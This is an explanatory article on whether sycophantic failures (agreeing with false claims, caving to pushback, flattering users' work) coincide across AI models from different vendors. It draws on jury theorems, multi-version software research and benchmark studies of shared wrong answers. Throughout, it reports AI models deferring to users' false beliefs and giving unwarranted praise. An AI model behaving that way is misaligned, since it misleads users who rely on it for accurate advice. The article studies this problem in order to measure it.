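# Correlation of sycophantic failures across AI model families

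## What correlated sycophantic failure means and how it is measured

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with, approve of or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Sycophantic failures in models from different companies are correlated if they occur together more often than expected from each model's own failure rate.

Suppose a user wrongly believes that antibiotics, which act on bacteria, cure influenza, which is caused by a virus. The user states this belief to an assistant made by one company and then, for a second opinion, to an assistant made by another. Both assistants may correct the user, or only one may, in which case their disagreement gives the user a reason to look further. If both agree with the user, the user has what looks like independent confirmation of a false belief and no such reason to question it.

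How often two assistants both agree with a false belief doesn't show whether they do so more often than chance would predict. Two very sycophantic assistants will often fail together by coincidence. Two good ones might rarely fail together, but still do so more often than chance would predict because they have exactly the same few weak spots.

A vendor is a company that develops and releases models, and a model family is a vendor's line of related models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini or Qwen. Vendors build assistants in roughly two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, where it picks up most of its facts and many popular misconceptions. In preference training, the vendor collects records of which of two or more answers people or other models preferred, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred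 ones. If raters like hearing that they are right, the model learns to tell them so. Vendors that share no code can still train their models on similar text and on the preferences of similar raters.

### What counts as sycophancy

At least three behaviours are called sycophancy. An assistant can agree with a false claim, as in the antibiotics case. This is capitulation when the assistant adopts the claim because the user asserts or repeats it. An assistant can also endorse an opinion. Finally, it can approve of a person or a plan, telling a user that a weak business idea is brilliant or that they behaved well in a quarrel when they behaved badly.

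Facts are the easiest of these to score because an answer key exists, but an assistant may agree with a false claim out of ignorance. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore limits sycophancy in the strict sense to claims that the model knows are false, and keeps only facts that the model judges correctly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) separates deference from ignorance by asking each question with and without the user's mistaken belief and counting the answers that change from correct to incorrect when the belief is included. The distinction matters when two models fail together. If both endorse antibiotics for influenza because neither has the fact right, the user is just as misinformed, but the cause is what the models learned about medicine, not how they treat users.

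Opinions have no correct answer to score against, so researchers check whether the model changes its position. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) count a case as opinion sycophancy when a model first takes a neutral position and then, after the user pushes back, endorses the user's opinion as its own. In their factual version, the model first corrects a false claim and then accepts it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a reply as sycophantic when affirming the user has displaced independent judgment, whether or not anything in the reply is false.

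Sycophantic approval of people and plans is the hardest kind to identify, because much approval is ordinary good manners. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise rate as bad. The model can warmly acknowledge the poem's appeal and still name its flaws, but it is sycophantic if it changes its assessment to suit the user and calls the poem excellent. Common scoring methods have trouble distinguishing warmth from sycophancy. When Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human comments in a more receptive tone, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the comments scored as markedly more sycophantic. This can mislead comparisons between vendors, because two assistants with the same polite style could both count as failures on a post where both correctly told the user that they were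 in the wrong.

Explicit praise is less ambiguous. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most of it exaggerates the quality of users' work, so a model can flatter users without changing its position on anything.

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" in different ways. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% agreed that preference training is its primary cause. They agreed much less when rating 24 specific behaviours, and the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 is perfect consistency. They rated switching from a correct to an incorrect position after the user objects as the most clearly sycophantic behaviour. Unwarranted praise also rated high (1.74 on a scale from −3 to +3), but deference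 conveyed through tone or by avoiding critique scored close to neutral, at 0.21.

The definition of sycophancy affects which models appear sycophantic. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks with opposite results for Gemini. It was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. An overlap between two vendors' failures on one of these tests is poor evidence of an overlap on the other.

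The forms of sycophancy may also be related differently inside different models. Baez and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise factual sycophancy from a model's internal activity, then tested them on opinion sycophancy. The classifier scored 0.91 for a Gemma model from Google and 0.61 for a Llama model from Meta, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result comes from only two small models, so it is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume that models that share one form of sycophancy also share the others.

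### The joint failure rate and its limits

Researchers can calculate overlap for any of these forms if they can mark each response as a failure or not. They give both models the same items (questions, claims or conversations) in the same format. For capitulation, only false claims count, because agreeing with a true claim is not a failure.

Let p₁ be the share of items on which model A fails and p₂ the share on which model B fails. The joint failure rate, meaning the share on which both fail, is then

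joint failure rate = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' failures, counting each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, derive this from the definition of covariance and use it on pairs of open-weight models that judge the same claims. The term p₁·p₂ is the overlap that pure coincidence would produce. Everything after the plus sign is the extra overlap, and it vanishes when ρ is 0.

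Suppose each assistant gives way on 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.30. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, of the claims. The square root is 0.16, so the correlation adds 0.30 × 0.16, or 4.8 percentage points. Both assistants therefore fail on 8.8% of the claims, and the four outcomes are as follows.

| | B corrects the user | B agrees with the user | Total |
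|---|---|---|---|
| A corrects the user | 68.8% | 11.2% | 80% |
| A agrees with the user | 11.2% | 8.8% | 20% |
| Total | 80% | 20% | 100% |

The lower row of the table covers the 20% of claims on which A endorses the user's false belief. B also fails on 44% of these, or 8.8% of all claims. The share of one model's failures on which another model also fails is called the conditional failure rate. Without correlation it would be 20%, B's ordinary failure rate. B is therefore more than twice as likely as usual to fail when the user needs it to correct A, though it still catches 56% of A's failures.

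Lowering each assistant's failure rate can reduce joint failures more than eliminating the correlation would. In this example, cutting ρ from 0.30 to zero would lower the joint failure rate from 8.8% to 4%. Halving both assistants' failure rates to 10%, with ρ still at 0.30, would lower it to 3.7%.

The separate failure rates also limit the overlap. The rate at which two models fail together cannot be higher than the lower of their separate rates, p₁ and p₂, or lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1 when that number is positive. For example, models that give way on 60% and 70% of claims must give way together on at least 30%, however differently their vendors built them. Gorbett and colleagues give the case of error rates of 10% and 5%, where the joint rate would be 0.5% under independence but could be as high as 5% with no change in either model's accuracy.

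When the two rates differ, the conditional failure rate depends on which model's failures are in the denominator. At the 5% maximum in that example, the weaker model fails on every item that the stronger one fails on, but the stronger model fails on only half of the items that the weaker one fails on. A study that reports a single conditional rate needs to specify which denominator it uses.

Unequal rates also cap ρ itself. The largest possible value is

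ρ_max = (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁·p₂) / √(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

which comes to about 0.69 for rates of 10% and 5%, and to only 0.28 for rates of 40% and 5%. A correlation of 0.28 looks modest. Between those last two models it would mean that the better one has no failures of its own at all, since the worse one shares every single one of them. Gorbett and colleagues deal with this by dividing ρ by its maximum, and comparisons between strong and weak models are hard to read without some such step.

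### Correlation from item difficulty

Some false beliefs are harder to resist than others, which alone is enough to make two models' failures coincide. A positive ρ therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models have something in common, such as training data or raters.

Two models' failures can be correlated even if nothing has passed between the models, because some claims are harder to resist than others. In a hypothetical test, half the claims are easy, such as that the Moon is made of cheese, and each model gives way on 5% of them. The other half are hard, such as plausible claims about drug interactions, and each model gives way on 45%. On any particular claim, the two models fail independently. Each model's average failure rate is 25%, so a naive calculation predicts that both fail on 6.25% of items. They actually fail together on 0.25% of the easy items and 20.25% of the hard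 ones, an average of 10.25%. The conditional failure rate is therefore 10.25% divided by 25%, or 41%, and the correlation is about 0.21.

This is because A's failure on a claim is evidence that the claim is hard. Nine in ten of A's failures are on hard claims, so the claims A failed are a much harder test for B than average claims.

Engineers worked this out decades ago for software. Makers of aircraft and nuclear protection systems sometimes run several separately written programs side by side, in the hope that one will be right where another has a bug. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the mathematics, which begins with a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee. Write θ for the difficulty of an input, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If programs fail independently on each given input, then over all inputs

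joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

conditional failure rate = mean of θ + (variance of θ) / (mean of θ)

With the two kinds of claim above, the mean is 0.25 and the variance 0.04, which gives 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 again. Variance is never negative, so the excess disappears only if every input is exactly as hard as every other. Littlewood and colleagues call that so unlikely in real problems that one can always expect positive correlation. The effect can be enormous for reliable systems. In their own toy example, a program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the figure that independence would give. (All this supposes that the same inputs are hard for both programs. Where they differ, a covariance takes the place of the variance, and the excess shrinks or can even turn negative.)

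Language models show the same structure even when no user pushes for an answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million rough numerical estimates from 15 open-weight models. Once they subtracted the average error for a given question and run, two answers from the same model were practically uncorrelated (−0.010 to +0.032). Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of answers from different models at 0.591. These figures do not apply to sycophancy, but they show that errors can be independent on each item and still strongly correlated over a whole test. Fortuna and Bertalanič add that shared knowledge from similar text, the construction of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce this correlation, so it does not identify its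 cause.

A researcher testing whether two vendors' models share a particular flaw will want to subtract item difficulty, but a user should not, because the user doesn't know whether a given belief is easy or hard. A user who knew it was hard would expect B to fail 45% of the time whatever A had said. Without that knowledge, the right estimate of B's failure rate when A has failed is 41%. On the generous assumption that both assistants always confirm true beliefs, B's agreement should count 4 to 1 in favour of the belief on its average record, but only about 2.4 to 1 once A has agreed. The second opinion is therefore weaker evidence than B's record suggests, whether the cause is common training or a tricky question.

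Subtracting difficulty can also mislead, because analysts can't observe difficulty directly and have to infer it from which questions models get wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined two large sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 72 models and the other 451. The models agreed far more than expected under a baseline that used only each model's overall ability. When the baseline also let questions differ in difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

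That could mean that earlier researchers mistook hard questions for shared flaws, or that the correction removed the correlation it was supposed to reveal. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and adjusting for difficulty removes the correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost uncorrelated, but the correlation returned as they added other vendors' models. They could not decide between the two readings for the set of 72 models. In the larger and more varied set, they found that clusters of models still followed developers and model families, and they concluded that some real excess similarity exists there. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They leave open what baseline would suit free-form text, which is what assistants mostly write.

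The joint and conditional failure rates avoid this problem because they are plain counts, but they still depend on the choice of items. A test of only the hard claims above would give a correlation of zero and a conditional failure rate of 45%, so one benchmark may give a lower ρ than another only because its questions are more uniform.

### Similar rates, the same items and the same wrong answer

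Claims that two models are "equally sycophantic" or "fail alike" can rest on different measurements. The weakest is a similar average rate of sycophancy. Two assistants that each give in on 20% of claims may do so on the same claims or on entirely different ones, and a leaderboard of averages doesn't show which. Equal scores can also have different causes, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that one model may be seeking the user's approval while the other is avoiding an argument.

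Failure on the same items requires a comparison item by item, and here the obvious statistic misleads. Two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time will match, both right or both wrong, on 90.5% of items, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates, so raw overlap mostly restates accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image-recognition networks with people, corrects for this with Cohen's kappa:

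κ = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

In the example with two 20% failure rates, the assistants match on 77.6% of claims against an expected 68%, so κ is 0.30, the same as ρ. The two are always equal when the failure rates are equal. When the rates differ, κ has the same weakness as ρ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that κ can never be high between systems whose accuracies differ substantially. Uncorrected joint failure rates, such as the matrix for 12 models in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), measure how often two models fail together, which matters in practice, but a weak pair can have the highest rate just because both models fail often.

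An even stricter standard requires both models to give the same wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, split this into two factors: how often both models are wrong, given that at least one is, and how often their wrong answers match, given that both are wrong. In the worked example, at least one assistant fails on 31.2% of claims, and both fail on 28% of those, which is the first factor. The joint failure rate for the same two assistants can therefore be reported as 8.8%, 28% or 44%, depending on the denominator.

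When two models capitulate to the same wrong answer from a user, their answers match automatically, so researchers learn almost nothing new from the match. But if two models choose the same wrong option out of ten and no user has suggested it, the match needs another explanation, either in the wording of the question or in what the models learned.

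## What theories of shared failure predict

The theories that could explain shared failures predate language models and come from work on juries, safety-critical software and hiring. They make different predictions about when separate people or systems will fail together.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest theory favours asking more judges. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group voting on two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and votes independently of the others. For an odd number of voters n,

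majority accuracy = Σ C(n, h)·pʰ·(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed from h = (n+1)/2 to h = n

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h voters out of n. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) draws three conclusions from this: a majority is more accurate than a single voter, larger groups are more accurate than smaller ones, and accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

Suppose each assistant corrects a user's false claim 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, a majority of three corrects the user 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2% and a majority of seven 96.7%. Adding two assistants changes the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both new assistants vote against it. At 80% accuracy, they reverse a wrong majority four times as often as a right one. Below 50% accuracy, they reverse right majorities more often than wrong ones, so larger groups do worse.

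The size of the majority also affects how likely it is to be correct. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, is correct with probability 0.938. That probability falls to 0.845 when the advisers split 8–6.

All of these figures hold only if votes are independent. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews later results that don't assume independence. Ladha (1992) derived conditions on average competence and overall dependence under which a majority of correlated voters is still more likely to be correct than the average voter. Strong positive correlation can keep the majority's accuracy from ever approaching certainty, while negative correlation between groups can raise it even when some voters are poorly informed.

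Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, attribute the correlation between jurors' votes to their shared evidence. Condorcet's model assumes that the truth is the only influence the votes have in common. But real jurors all see the same evidence, and if it points to the wrong person, adding jurors only makes the wrong verdict more certain. Accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way. For language models, the closest equivalent to this shared evidence is the text they all learned from.

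One repair is to assume that voters are independent only when the problem and everything else that influences all of them are held fixed. But Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that voters' independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. A model that is right 80% of the time overall may be right only 30% of the time on one misconception. Holding the claim fixed makes independence more plausible, but the assumption that each voter is usually right may then fail.

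### Separately written software

In N-version programming, a system runs several separately written programs and follows the majority of their outputs. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, any joint failures beyond the number expected under independence come from variation in difficulty between inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) therefore point out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that the failure rate, whether low or high, doesn't show whether programs fail independently.

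Shared failures can make majority voting much less reliable even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on 0.02% of inputs on average, with a few inputs on which up to 10% of programs fail. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

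They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable when more than half of the population fails on some inputs. Suppose 5% of models accept a typical false claim, but one claim in ten is so persuasive that 60% accept it. A single model fails on 10.5% of claims, a majority of three on 7.1% and a majority of five on 6.9%. With seven models the rate rises to 7.1%, and it approaches 10% as the panel grows, because a large panel almost always accepts the persuasive claims.

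Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and

joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A)·(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Two models can fail together less often than independence would predict, because the covariance of their failure rates across claims, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the earlier example, model A gives way on 5% of the easy half of the claims and 45% of the hard half. Suppose it is paired with each of three partners that, like A, fail on 25% of claims on average. With a partner that has the same weak spots, the joint failure rate is 10.25%. With one that gives way on 25% of both halves, it is 6.25%, the rate expected under independence.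 With one that gives way on 45% of A's easy claims and 5% of its hard ones, it is only 2.25%.

It is doubtful that anyone can obtain a negative covariance in practice, and Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming one in a real application. They think it reasonable to believe that different methods always produce somewhat different difficulties, which makes the Eckhardt–Lee result the pessimistic extreme. They also warn against choosing a partner only because it is different. A partner that gives way on 80% of A's easy claims and 50% of its hard ones has a negative covariance with A, but the two fail together on 13.25% of claims, a higher rate than for two models of type A.

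### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already passed several million tests.

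Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 such inputs. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at their 99% level.

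Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so being taught at the same university doesn't explain them. They suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

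Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They blamed a "casual programming process" and inadequate testing, and argued that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, had found just one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the Los Angeles team had tested for independence, and that programs can fail on the same input through different faults. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one their critics favoured, which likewise found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question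 of independence.

Using the majority vote of three programs still helped a great deal, though far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for majorities of three. With independent failures, the second rate would have been about 0.000001. Littlewood and colleagues stress that these are averages. Some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

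### Algorithmic monoculture

The software models assume that the teams work separately. In an algorithmic monoculture, by contrast, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, so one unexpected flaw could affect all of them at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a failure, and even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

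In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. A firm can use its own private ranking or a more accurate shared one. Errors in the rankings can follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking with d pairs of candidates in the wrong order has a probability proportional to φ⁻ᵈ. A higher φ means a more accurate ranking.

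For a small case, let three candidates be worth 10, 1 and 0 to either firm, with φ = 2 for the private rankings and φ = 2.2 for the algorithm. A private ranking puts the star first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 60.2% of the time. Working through all the possible rankings gives the average value of each firm's hire:

| | Firm 2 uses its own ranking | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
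| Firm 1 uses its own ranking | 4.78 each | Firm 1: 4.68; Firm 2: 4.99 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm | Firm 1: 4.99; Firm 2: 4.68 | 4.74 each |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but if both switch, both end up worse off (4.74, down from 4.78). Two firms that share one list both miss the star candidate whenever it ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. Separate lists are each less accurate, but both firms miss her only 11.6% of the time because the second firm has another chance to pick her.

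The loss here is under 1%, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In one, the shared algorithm reduces total value by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, the effect disappears, and with some kinds of noise a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking. A follow-up, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result shows that better individual accuracy doesn't guarantee better collective results, but not that the loss is usually large.

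Firms rarely share a whole system, but they often share parts of one. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same data or the same underlying model will tend to fail the same people. They measure this by dividing the rate at which all systems fail a person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A value of 1 means that shared failures are no more common than independence predicts. The two assistants in the first worked example, which fail together on 8.8% of claims instead of the expected 4%, would score 2.2.

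Their cleanest test varied whether classifiers shared training data. They trained simple classifiers for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job and whether the same person has health insurance. In one condition all the classifiers learned from records of the same people, and in the other each learned from records of different people from the same source. Sharing records usually but not always made failures more concentrated on the same people, although error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions. The counts of people failed by every classifier were unstable.

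Sharing a large pretrained model gave mixed results. In an image task, Bommasani and colleagues expected classifiers built on the same pretrained model to overlap more than classifiers trained from scratch. They overlapped less. The researchers' guess is that the from-scratch classifiers all picked up the quirks of one small set of photographs, while broad pretraining protected the others from doing so. In the language tasks, the adaptation method that left the pretrained model untouched gave the most overlap, as expected. But a method that kept 99.92% of the pretrained parameters fixed gave about as much overlap as one that changed them all. The hypothesis is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a simple count of shared parts won't predict how much two systems overlap. (All of this predates today's assistants. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language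 Models*, have since tested the hypothesis on language models and simulated a hiring market with them.)

Monoculture can also benefit applicants. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a market with many firms and a fixed number of jobs. If every firm evaluates applicants independently, an applicant needs only one firm to score them highly, and with many firms and well-behaved errors the jobs go almost entirely to the strongest people. Firms do much better this way than with a shared algorithm, but applicants on average do not. Under a shared algorithm, an applicant who scores well at one firm scores well at all of them and can choose between them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. The same number of people go without a job either way, because the number of jobs is fixed. Some strong applicants do worse under a shared algorithm, because one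 bad score shuts them out of every firm.

### What follows for sycophancy

Suppose first that question difficulty is the only cause of shared failures. Failures will still be correlated across vendors on any test that mixes easy and hard claims, but the failures of two models from the same vendor should overlap no more than those of two models from different vendors. If they do overlap more, something besides difficulty is also causing shared failures.

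On Dietrich and List's account, shared training text should produce a different pattern, with failures clustered on the claims about which the text is misleading. The models should often be wrong about those claims even before a user pushes them. Consulting another vendor's model would help little if it had learned from the same text. The photograph experiment also suggests, though this is a guess, that a small, narrow dataset used by several vendors could make their models' failures more alike than an enormous collection of general text would.

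Training every assistant to be more agreeable correlates their failures only if it makes them more likely to fail in some situations than in others, and those situations are the same across models. Suppose training raises every model's failure rate from 10% to 30% on all claims alike. The joint failure rate for two models goes from 1% to 9%, but the correlation stays at zero because no claim is harder than any other. If training instead raises the rate to 50% when the user sounds personally invested and leaves it at 10% otherwise, with half the claims of each kind, the average is still 30%, but the joint rate is 13% and the correlation is 0.19. Vendors that train against sycophancy in different situations could reduce this overlap, as in the Littlewood–Miller model.

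Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies only partly to assistants, because they don't compete for a single candidate, but its point about the value of an independent second look still holds. If two assistants each fail on 20% of claims and their failures are independent, both fail on 4% of claims. If both vendors then adopt a better common component that cuts each failure rate to 15% but raises the correlation between failures to 0.5, the joint rate rises to 8.6%. The change helps people who ask one assistant but leaves people who cross-check with a second one worse off.

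The benefit to applicants that Peng and Garg describe does not carry over to sycophancy, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs, and users do not compete for a fixed number of corrections. Correlation still has a smaller upside. If each assistant fails on 20% of claims, raising the correlation between their failures from zero to 0.30 increases the share of claims on which both correct the user from 64% to 68.8%. The share on which both fail also rises, because the assistants split less often.

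### Where the analogy weakens

The biggest difference is that in sycophancy the user supplies the wrong answer. One objection to Knight and Leveson was that they counted a majority of programs as failing even when the programs gave different wrong outputs. The critics said a voting system produces a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no usable output has also failed, which is fair for a missile defence program. But a person who gets two different wrong answers from two assistants can at least see that something is wrong.

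Two assistants that fail on the same question may still give different wrong answers, but this protection disappears when both adopt the user's claim. Suppose two assistants fail on the same 8.8% of questions. If each picks at random among four wrong answers, they agree on a wrong answer for only 2.2% of questions. If both adopt the user's claim, they agree on all 8.8%. A given joint failure rate is therefore more dangerous under sycophancy than in ordinary question answering.

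The user also controls part of the difficulty through phrasing. In the software models, difficulty is a property of the input. The operator of a nuclear plant, for example, can't make an emergency easier by describing it differently. But asking about antibiotics and influenza without stating a belief may turn a hard item into an easy one for both language models, so difficulty measured with one phrasing may not hold for another.

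Eckhardt and Lee's programs were also random draws from a large population, whereas users choose among a handful of vendors that watch and imitate each other. Even if the theories are right about the average pair of models, they can't predict the overlap between two particular assistants. Littlewood and colleagues similarly concluded that software engineers have to measure the dependence between programs rather than assume it.

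## How often models give the same wrong answer when no user pushes them

Most measurements of how often language models make the same mistakes come from tests with an answer key, in which no user suggests an answer. Shared wrong answers on these tests therefore reflect what the models have learned rather than deference to a user. They still matter for sycophancy, because a model is unlikely to correct a user's false belief if it has learned the same falsehood.

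### Shared wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

In an early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, many with ten options. For each pair of models, Bradley counted how often they picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. Every pair did so more often than random guessing would produce, by 2.97 standard deviations for the least similar pair and 13.15 for the median pair.

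These scores rule out luck, but they grow with the number of questions, so they don't measure how large the overlap is. Kim and colleagues measured it on two public leaderboards. The one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face covered 349 open-weight models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's Helm covered 71 models, including proprietary ones, on 14,042 questions with four options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on Helm. Random choice among the wrong options would give about 13% and 33%. Every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One Google model and one model from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link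 between them.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. If two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, they share a wrong answer on 1.2% of all questions when both are wrong on 2% of them, and on 12% when both are wrong on 20%.

Two models can also agree more often than random guessing would predict just because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Models may favour certain positions in the list of options too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) corrects for position by shuffling each model's wrong answers between questions. GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Claude Haiku from Anthropic picked the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed, or 67%, compared with 31% after shuffling. The correction barely changed the baseline, since pure guessing would give 33%, but 15 questions is a small sample.

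Tieman and Markou use a stricter baseline. For each pair of their 38 models, they estimate how often the other 36 models' wrong answers to a question match. A wrong answer that all the models tend to give therefore doesn't count as evidence of a link between two particular ones. This correction is right for finding unusually similar pairs, but for a user with a false belief, a wrong answer that all the models tend to give is the worst case, because no choice of second model will help.

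Some shared errors are mistakes in the test. All 37 of Bradley's models missed the same 160 questions, and on seven of these at least 36 models chose the same wrong option. On six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and the models agreed less on the other 153 questions.

Errors in the answer key can distort comparisons between weak and strong models. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions and every model is marked wrong on them. Those questions make up 5% of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but 40% of the errors of a model that scores 95%. Strong models would then appear to share a larger fraction of their errors even if they had no misconceptions in common.

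### Vendor, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how the match rate changes when two models share a vendor or a base architecture, and when both are more accurate. Their coefficients imply the following rates for pairs of models that are otherwise average. (Helm doesn't record the architecture of its proprietary models.)

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
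|---|---|---|
| Different vendors | 40% | 60% |
| Same vendor | 46% | 62% |
| Same vendor and same base architecture | 54% | not available |
| Different vendors, both one standard deviation more accurate | 45% | 74% |

A common origin matters more than accuracy on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes many adaptations of the same underlying models. On Helm, higher accuracy adds about 14 percentage points and a shared vendor only 2. The tiny standard errors understate the uncertainty in these estimates because the same models appear in many pairs. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, each of the 349 models appears in 348 of the 60,726 pairs.

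Higher accuracy could raise the match rate without making models otherwise more alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. A weak model that guesses will spread its errors over all the wrong options, while a strong model errs mostly on questions where one wrong option is persuasive.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same trend with their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). The version of Cohen's kappa described earlier corrects for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as a match. It also ignores confidence, so it treats a model that favours an option by 51 to 49 the same as one that favours it by 99 to 1. CAPA addresses both problems.

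For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For example, if one model assigns 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 to four options and the other assigns 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, the sum is 0.485. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions.

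The next step is to calculate how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models assign to the correct option. The calculation spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so for questions with k options

expected agreement = a₁·a₂ + (1−a₁)·(1−a₂)·(average of 1/(k−1))

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

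With four options and a₁ = a₂ = 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.74 would give a CAPA of 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would.

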